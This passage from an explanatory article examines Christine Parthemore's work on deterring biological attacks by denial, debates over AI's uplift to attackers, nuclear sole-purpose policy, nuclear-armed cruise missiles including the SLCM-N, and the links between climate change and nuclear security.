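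Both effects are possible, since one concerns American weakness and the other concerns the risk of an outbreak reaching the attacker's own people. But if Cross and Carus are right, the attacks that denial is best suited to prevent were already unlikely. They consider assassination, sabotage and economic damage more likely. Those are small, covert operations, similar to the rival-state attacks in the 2019 summary, and a fast vaccine program would do little to stop them.

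### What AI changes

The 2021 article mentions AI only as a way for defenders to improve the genetic surveillance that gives early warning. At the 2019 workshop, many participants hoped that AI would speed up the search for new drugs and help investigators tell an attack from a natural outbreak, but the group also discussed how advances in biology and computing could help attackers.

That second possibility now dominates the debate. Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026) argue in the Harvard Belfer Center report *Deterrence by Resilience* that AI, cheaper DNA synthesis and automated laboratories are giving new groups abilities that only state programs once had. They therefore consider both denial and punishment "increasingly insufficient". They propose "deterrence by resilience", which combines prevention, detection, attribution, response and long-term recovery to convince adversaries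 that an attack would not succeed or spread. Much of this is what Parthemore and Weber call denial. The main additions are rules for AI models and biological data, and a greater emphasis on recovery.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is more skeptical about how much AI helps an attacker. She argued in 2024 that language models supply information but not the practical skill that comes from years in a laboratory. AI has advanced quickly since then. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues cite an estimate by the evaluation group METR that the length of task AI agents can complete on their own has doubled about every 4.3 months since 2023. METR's tasks were mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, so the estimate is weak evidence about laboratory work. Cross and Carus called AI's effect on the biological threat "untested and unproven" in 2025, and knew of no public experiment that had tested AI advice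 in a practical setting.

The Livermore participants generally expected new technology to help defenders more than terrorists, because they thought most individuals and small groups would still be unable to store, move and deliver a weapon. Arnold and Mauroni complain that imagined AI weapons distract officials from programs that already exist. These points don't refute Parthemore's case, but they raise the standard a defense must meet, because a wider range of attackers and agents leaves more ways for it to fail.

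### The Pentagon's "denial defense"

On March 12, 2026, the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency and National Defense University presented *A Framework for Biological Weapons Deterrence* to more than 100 senior officials and experts. Tune (2026) reports in *DTRA, NDU Host High-Stakes Rollout of New Biological Weapons Deterrence Framework* that the discussion centered on a "denial defense" that would convince adversaries that biological weapons will bring them no strategic advantage. The framework's three parts cover training and surveillance, limits on adversaries' access to pathogens and expertise, and AI-assisted attribution to hold attackers accountable.

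The third part is closer to punishment than to denial, and so was the main speech. Robert Kadlec, the Assistant Secretary who now runs the office Parthemore once advised, said those who use biological weapons "will regret their choice". CSR paid Kadlec for biosecurity advice in 2023, but this is weak evidence that CSR influenced the framework. Tune does not mention CSR, and the idea of denial is much older than Parthemore's article.

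One of the framework's authors soon stressed the limits of denial. In *Defining the Palette of Biodeterrence*, DiEuliis and Giordano (2026) call denial important but "by itself insufficient" because it is reactive. Even excellent detectors can miss a new agent, and soldiers and civilians fall ill while vaccines are being made and distributed. They would add disruption, such as sanctions and the interception of equipment, and a long-term effort to reduce what adversaries are able to build. They criticize denial in general, and Parthemore and Weber could accept much of the criticism, since they too wanted to restrict access to dangerous materials.

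The political unity that Parthemore and Weber considered essential now looks further away than it did in 2021. The Livermore participants judged that the technology for a strong defense was largely available, but that nobody had assembled it into a working system. Meanwhile, the government had closed or scaled back several biosecurity bodies, including the White House's central coordinating office, and public trust in health agencies had fallen further. Buchanan and colleagues report that many experts thought the country was more vulnerable to biological threats than ever.

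## What nuclear policies has Parthemore argued for?

Parthemore wants nuclear weapons to serve fewer purposes. She and Weber asked the United States to stop using them to deter biological attacks, and between 2016 and 2019 she wrote several articles supporting limits on nuclear-armed cruise missiles. American policy has moved in the opposite direction on both issues. She also ran a research project on how climate change and the spread of nuclear power could increase nuclear dangers.

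### Nuclear threats against biological attack

In their September 2021 article on deterrence by denial, Parthemore and Weber urged the Biden administration to adopt "sole purpose", the policy that nuclear weapons exist only to deter nuclear attack and, if necessary, respond to it. Joe Biden had supported the idea before becoming president. His officials were then writing a Nuclear Posture Review, the document in which a new administration usually sets out its nuclear policy. Sole purpose would have ended the long American practice of leaving open a nuclear response to a devastating biological attack.

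The proposal's premises were that the nuclear threat is risky and that it is less likely to work than denial. Siegmann (2024) makes the same case more fully in *Deterrence without destruction*. One objection to the nuclear threat is that it can be hard to establish who is responsible for a biological attack, as the long argument over the origin of COVID-19 illustrates. Another is that using nuclear threats for more purposes may weaken the taboo against nuclear use. Siegmann adds that the threat has a poor record, since Washington still accuses Russia, Iran and North Korea of pursuing biological weapons. That point is weaker, because a threat that fails to stop a government from building a weapon may still stop it from using one.

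Defenders of the threat argue that a biological attack could kill as many people as a nuclear one, and that the United States cannot reply in kind because it has given up biological and chemical weapons. They often cite the Gulf War. In January 1991, President George H. W. Bush warned Saddam Hussein in a letter that Iraq would pay "a terrible price" for using chemical or biological weapons, and Iraq, which had both, used neither. But Bush did not mention nuclear weapons, and the same letter warned Iraq not to destroy Kuwait's oil fields, which Iraqi troops then set on fire.

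If critics of deterrence by denial are right that the defenses are not ready, a sole purpose policy would remove one deterrent before the other exists. Parthemore and Weber could answer that little would be lost, because few governments believe an American president would start a nuclear war over an outbreak of uncertain origin. That answer is more convincing for a secret release than for a mass attack in an open war, when the attacker would be obvious.

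The Biden administration rejected the proposal in its October 2022 review, concluding that sole purpose would bring "an unacceptable level of risk" because rivals were developing non-nuclear weapons that could do damage on a strategic scale. It kept sole purpose as a long-term goal and called deterring nuclear attack the "fundamental role" of the arsenal. It also promised not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear states that honor the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but left open a nuclear response to a narrow range of non-nuclear attacks by other countries. President Trump's second administration has not adopted sole purpose either, so nuclear retaliation for a catastrophic biological attack remains an option.

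### The case against nuclear-armed cruise missiles

A cruise missile flies to its target under engine power, often at low altitude, like a small pilotless jet. Armed forces regularly fire conventional ones, and some types can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead. Parthemore objects to nuclear-armed cruise missiles partly because of this overlap. In June 2016, while she was in Tokyo, van der Meer and Parthemore (2016) pointed out in *Revive Arms Control and Start with Nuclear-Armed Cruise Missiles* that a country under attack cannot tell which warhead a missile carries until it lands. A government that assumes the worst might answer a conventional strike with nuclear weapons. They also worried that smaller warheads look more "usable", and that a "limited" nuclear exchange could quickly grow.

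The Russian scholar Vladimir Baranovsky took up the argument in *Nuclear-Armed Cruise Missiles* (2018), citing Parthemore's work. He writes that uncertainty might in theory make an attacker more careful, but military planners tend to prepare for the worst case. The danger is greatest if the missiles seem to be heading for a country's nuclear command centers, because its leaders may fear losing the ability to respond.

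The closest thing to a real test came in March 2022, when India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan, another nuclear power, and Pakistan did not retaliate. That is mildly reassuring, but it was a single unarmed missile in peacetime. Holding back would be much harder if several missiles were aimed at command posts during a war.

Among American weapons, Parthemore at first argued mainly against the long-range standoff weapon, a new missile for Air Force bombers. In *The ambiguity challenge*, Parthemore (2017) wrote that the Pentagon planned to replace 575 older missiles with about 1,000 of the new ones and put them on its new stealth bomber. She thought this could alarm potential adversaries, and she hoped that ending the program might help turn other countries away from such weapons.

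She and Weber published two articles on nuclear weapons in 2019. The first, "Smarter US modernization, without new nuclear weapons", appeared in January in *Nuclear modernization* (2019), a special issue of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists on questions facing the new Congress. In *Cruise Control*, published in July, Weber and Parthemore (2019) explored a plan to limit and eventually eliminate all nuclear-armed cruise missiles, whether launched from the air, sea or land. The plan was much broader than the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, under which Washington and Moscow gave up only ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. The treaty ended that August, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of cheating.

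### Who would join, and who would check?

Only France, Russia and the United States openly had nuclear-armed cruise missiles in 2016, but van der Meer and Parthemore also wanted to stop other countries from acquiring them. They described several possible treaty groupings, each with its own obstacle, but did not settle on one.

| Parties | Possible agreement | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| United States and China | China forgoes the missiles and the US drops its new air-launched one | China wanted deeper American and Russian cuts first |
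| United States and Russia | Halt new investment, cut existing stocks, or both | Doubts about Russia's compliance with the INF Treaty |
| United States, Russia, France and Britain | Joint limits | The French and British arsenals are far smaller |
| China, India and Pakistan | Keep the missiles out of the region | India and Pakistan were developing nuclear-capable models |
| United States alone | Cancel new missiles or withdraw existing ones | Allies would need reassurance |

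They thought that if any country acted alone, it would probably be the United States, because of its strong conventional forces. Weber later wrote *Nuclear ‘cruise control’ can stop a spiraling new arms race* on his own for The Hill. He proposed starting with Washington and Moscow and letting China, India and Pakistan join later. He reported "broad support and enthusiasm" from current and former officials in several countries, including Russia, but Baranovsky had found hardly any official reaction or expert debate there since the idea began to circulate in 2015.

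Baranovsky also counted eight countries that had such missiles or could arm their cruise missiles with nuclear warheads. Russia and the United States could give theirs up and still rely on ballistic missiles, which are faster and provide most of their deterrence. But Pakistan sees its cruise missiles as protection against India, and France's have political as well as military importance. It would be difficult to write a single rule that suits all eight.

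Van der Meer and Parthemore called verification one of the hardest problems, since inspectors would have to confirm that a country's remaining cruise missiles were conventional. They suggested that an existing international partnership on disarmament verification or a new technical group study the question, and pointed to the inspections that Washington and Moscow had already negotiated for other weapons. Weber considered the task "challenging but doable". Baranovsky agreed that intrusive inspections could work in principle, but only after long negotiations in a better political climate.

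Verification is a particular problem on submarines. Perkovich (2022), in *Taxpayers Should Question the Pitch to Fund Another Naval Nuclear Weapon*, doubts that the US Navy would let Russian or Chinese inspectors aboard to count missiles, and thinks the Senate would reject a treaty without on-site checks. Verification is the least developed part of the proposal, because Parthemore and her co-authors identified who might solve the problem but did not work out an inspection system.

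The prospects have worsened since then. New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits* (2026), Vladimir Putin had offered in September 2025 to observe its main limits for another year if the United States did the same. Those limits would still have done little to restrict cruise missiles, because the treaty counted each heavy bomber as one warhead, although a B-52H could carry up to 20 of the missiles.

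### The dispute over the SLCM-N

Parthemore hoped to stop weapons like the SLCM-N, the US nuclear-armed sea-launched cruise missile. The Navy previously had a nuclear version of the Tomahawk cruise missile. President George H. W. Bush ordered tactical nuclear weapons off ships in 1991, and President Obama decided in 2010 to retire the nuclear Tomahawk. The first Trump administration proposed a replacement in its 2018 nuclear posture review, after what Harvey and Soofer (2022) describe in *Strengthening deterrence with SLCM-N* as aggressive Russian behavior.

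President Biden's administration announced in March 2022 that it would cancel the missile. In its review that October, the administration called the weapon "no longer necessary" because American submarines already carried the W76-2, a low-yield warhead on a ballistic missile. Several senior officers disagreed. Congress continued the program, and in December 2023 it passed a law requiring the Pentagon to develop the missile. Two years later, President Trump announced that a planned class of battleships would carry it. The Heritage Foundation (2025), which supports more low-yield weapons, thought the missile was unlikely to be ready before 2034.

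Supporters say the missile fills a gap. Russia has many more short-range nuclear weapons than the United States and might use one or two to win a conventional war. A president with few small weapons nearby might then have to choose between backing down and launching a much larger strike. Soofer and Harvey, who once held the second-ranking post in the Pentagon office that Parthemore advised, argue that a missile at sea would be close to the fighting, hard to destroy and quick to use. China's buildup adds to the argument because, according to the Atlantic Council's *Nuclear priorities for the Trump administration* (2026), the United States will soon have to deter two rivals with arsenals as large as its own.

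Perkovich thinks existing weapons already fill the gap. Admiral Charles Richard, then head of US Strategic Command, had asked for a low-yield, non-ballistic weapon that could survive an attack, stay in the region and be ready without visible preparations. Perkovich replies that bombs and air-launched cruise missiles meet most of these requirements, and that the W76-2 needs no visible preparation. No single existing weapon meets them all, so the question is whether one weapon has to. The new missile would also displace conventional ones. A Virginia-class submarine could carry up to 16, each replacing a conventional missile that the Navy might need against China.

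Kimball (2022), in *New Tactical Nuclear Weapons?*, considers the numerical gap meaningless. He puts Russia's short-range warheads at 1,000 to 2,000 and America's at 320, but says neither side would want to use more than a handful. He also makes Parthemore's argument about ambiguity: once American ships carry both nuclear and conventional cruise missiles, every conventional launch could look like a nuclear one. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2020) found that ambiguity would probably return even if the new missile came only in a nuclear version, because an adversary would no longer know which vessels carried nuclear weapons. The W76-2 has a similar drawback, since a ballistic missile carrying it looks on radar like one carrying much larger warheads.

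In December 2025 Weber published an article objecting to putting the missile on the new battleships. Parthemore did not co-write it, but a reply to it bears on her views. In *Full Steam Ahead on the SLCM-N* (2026), Trachtenberg, a senior Pentagon policy official in the first Trump administration, defends the missile. He says Weber would answer a small nuclear attack with "overwhelming retaliation", a threat Trachtenberg thinks no enemy would believe. He adds that American tactical weapons helped deter a Soviet invasion during the Cold War, and that Russia has long deployed missiles that can carry nuclear or conventional warheads without appearing to find them destabilizing.

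Russia's willingness to run a risk does not show that the risk is small, and the absence of a Soviet invasion has several possible explanations. Trachtenberg's argument about reciprocity is stronger. Russia was supposed to remove nuclear weapons from its surface ships after the United States did, but he says it did not. That counts against the unilateral step van der Meer and Parthemore considered. It is a weaker objection to a mutual ban with inspections, though it helps explain why American officials would insist on inspections.

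### Climate change and nuclear power

In 2016, Parthemore began the forerunner of CSR's Climate-Nuclear-Security Project. With MacArthur Foundation support, she and Janne Nolan led a working group of retired officers, diplomats, scholars, journalists and others. Lawfare described the central problem at the group's first meeting, in May 2017, as how to avoid both catastrophic climate change and nuclear war while meeting the world's growing demand for energy.

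In the group's first report, *A Framework for Understanding and Managing the Intersection of Climate Change*, Parthemore and Nolan (2017) complained that most discussion of climate and nuclear issues stopped at whether nuclear power reduces greenhouse gas emissions. They wrote that climate change gives governments a reason to build reactors, but also brings droughts, floods and migration that can weaken those governments and make nuclear sites harder to protect. Extreme heat can interfere with power generation just when people need it most. The spread of nuclear technology can also bring a country closer to being able to make a bomb, a condition known as nuclear latency, because plants that enrich uranium for fuel can enrich it further for weapons.

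The report's examples include Bangladesh, where Russia was helping build reactors while the country faced rising seas and terrorism. Jordan wanted nuclear energy partly to remove salt from seawater, as refugees and a changing climate strained its water supply. Nigeria was pursuing nuclear power amid drought and terrorist violence. India has nuclear weapons but has not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It was citing climate change to argue for admission to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members control nuclear exports.

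These cases are more relevant to reactor safety than to the spread of weapons. None of the first three involves a move toward a bomb, and a country that buys its reactor fuel abroad does not need an enrichment plant. Members of the group disagreed about how much civilian nuclear technology adds to security problems, and the group's framework shows how the risks might connect but does not estimate how likely that is.

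Parthemore and Nolan recommended war games that combine climate, nuclear and security crises in regions such as South Asia and the Middle East. They also wanted experts to explain the dangers more clearly to the public and to show policymakers the effects on health and infrastructure at home. The Center for Climate and Security (2017) recommended that countries choosing nuclear power use the safest reactor designs, modern security and monitoring systems, and good climate modeling.

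The project took no side on whether the world should build more reactors. "We must map the risks and opportunities involved with all potential outcomes," Parthemore said when the report came out. The Center for Climate and Security's briefing *Connecting Nuclear and Climate Policy in the Biden Administration* (2020) applied the same reasoning to countries that abandon nuclear energy, which would also affect safety and the spread of weapons. George Washington University's *New Nuclear Energy* (2024) reports that the United States and 21 other countries pledged in 2023 to triple nuclear energy by 2050, with little public discussion of what that would mean for security.
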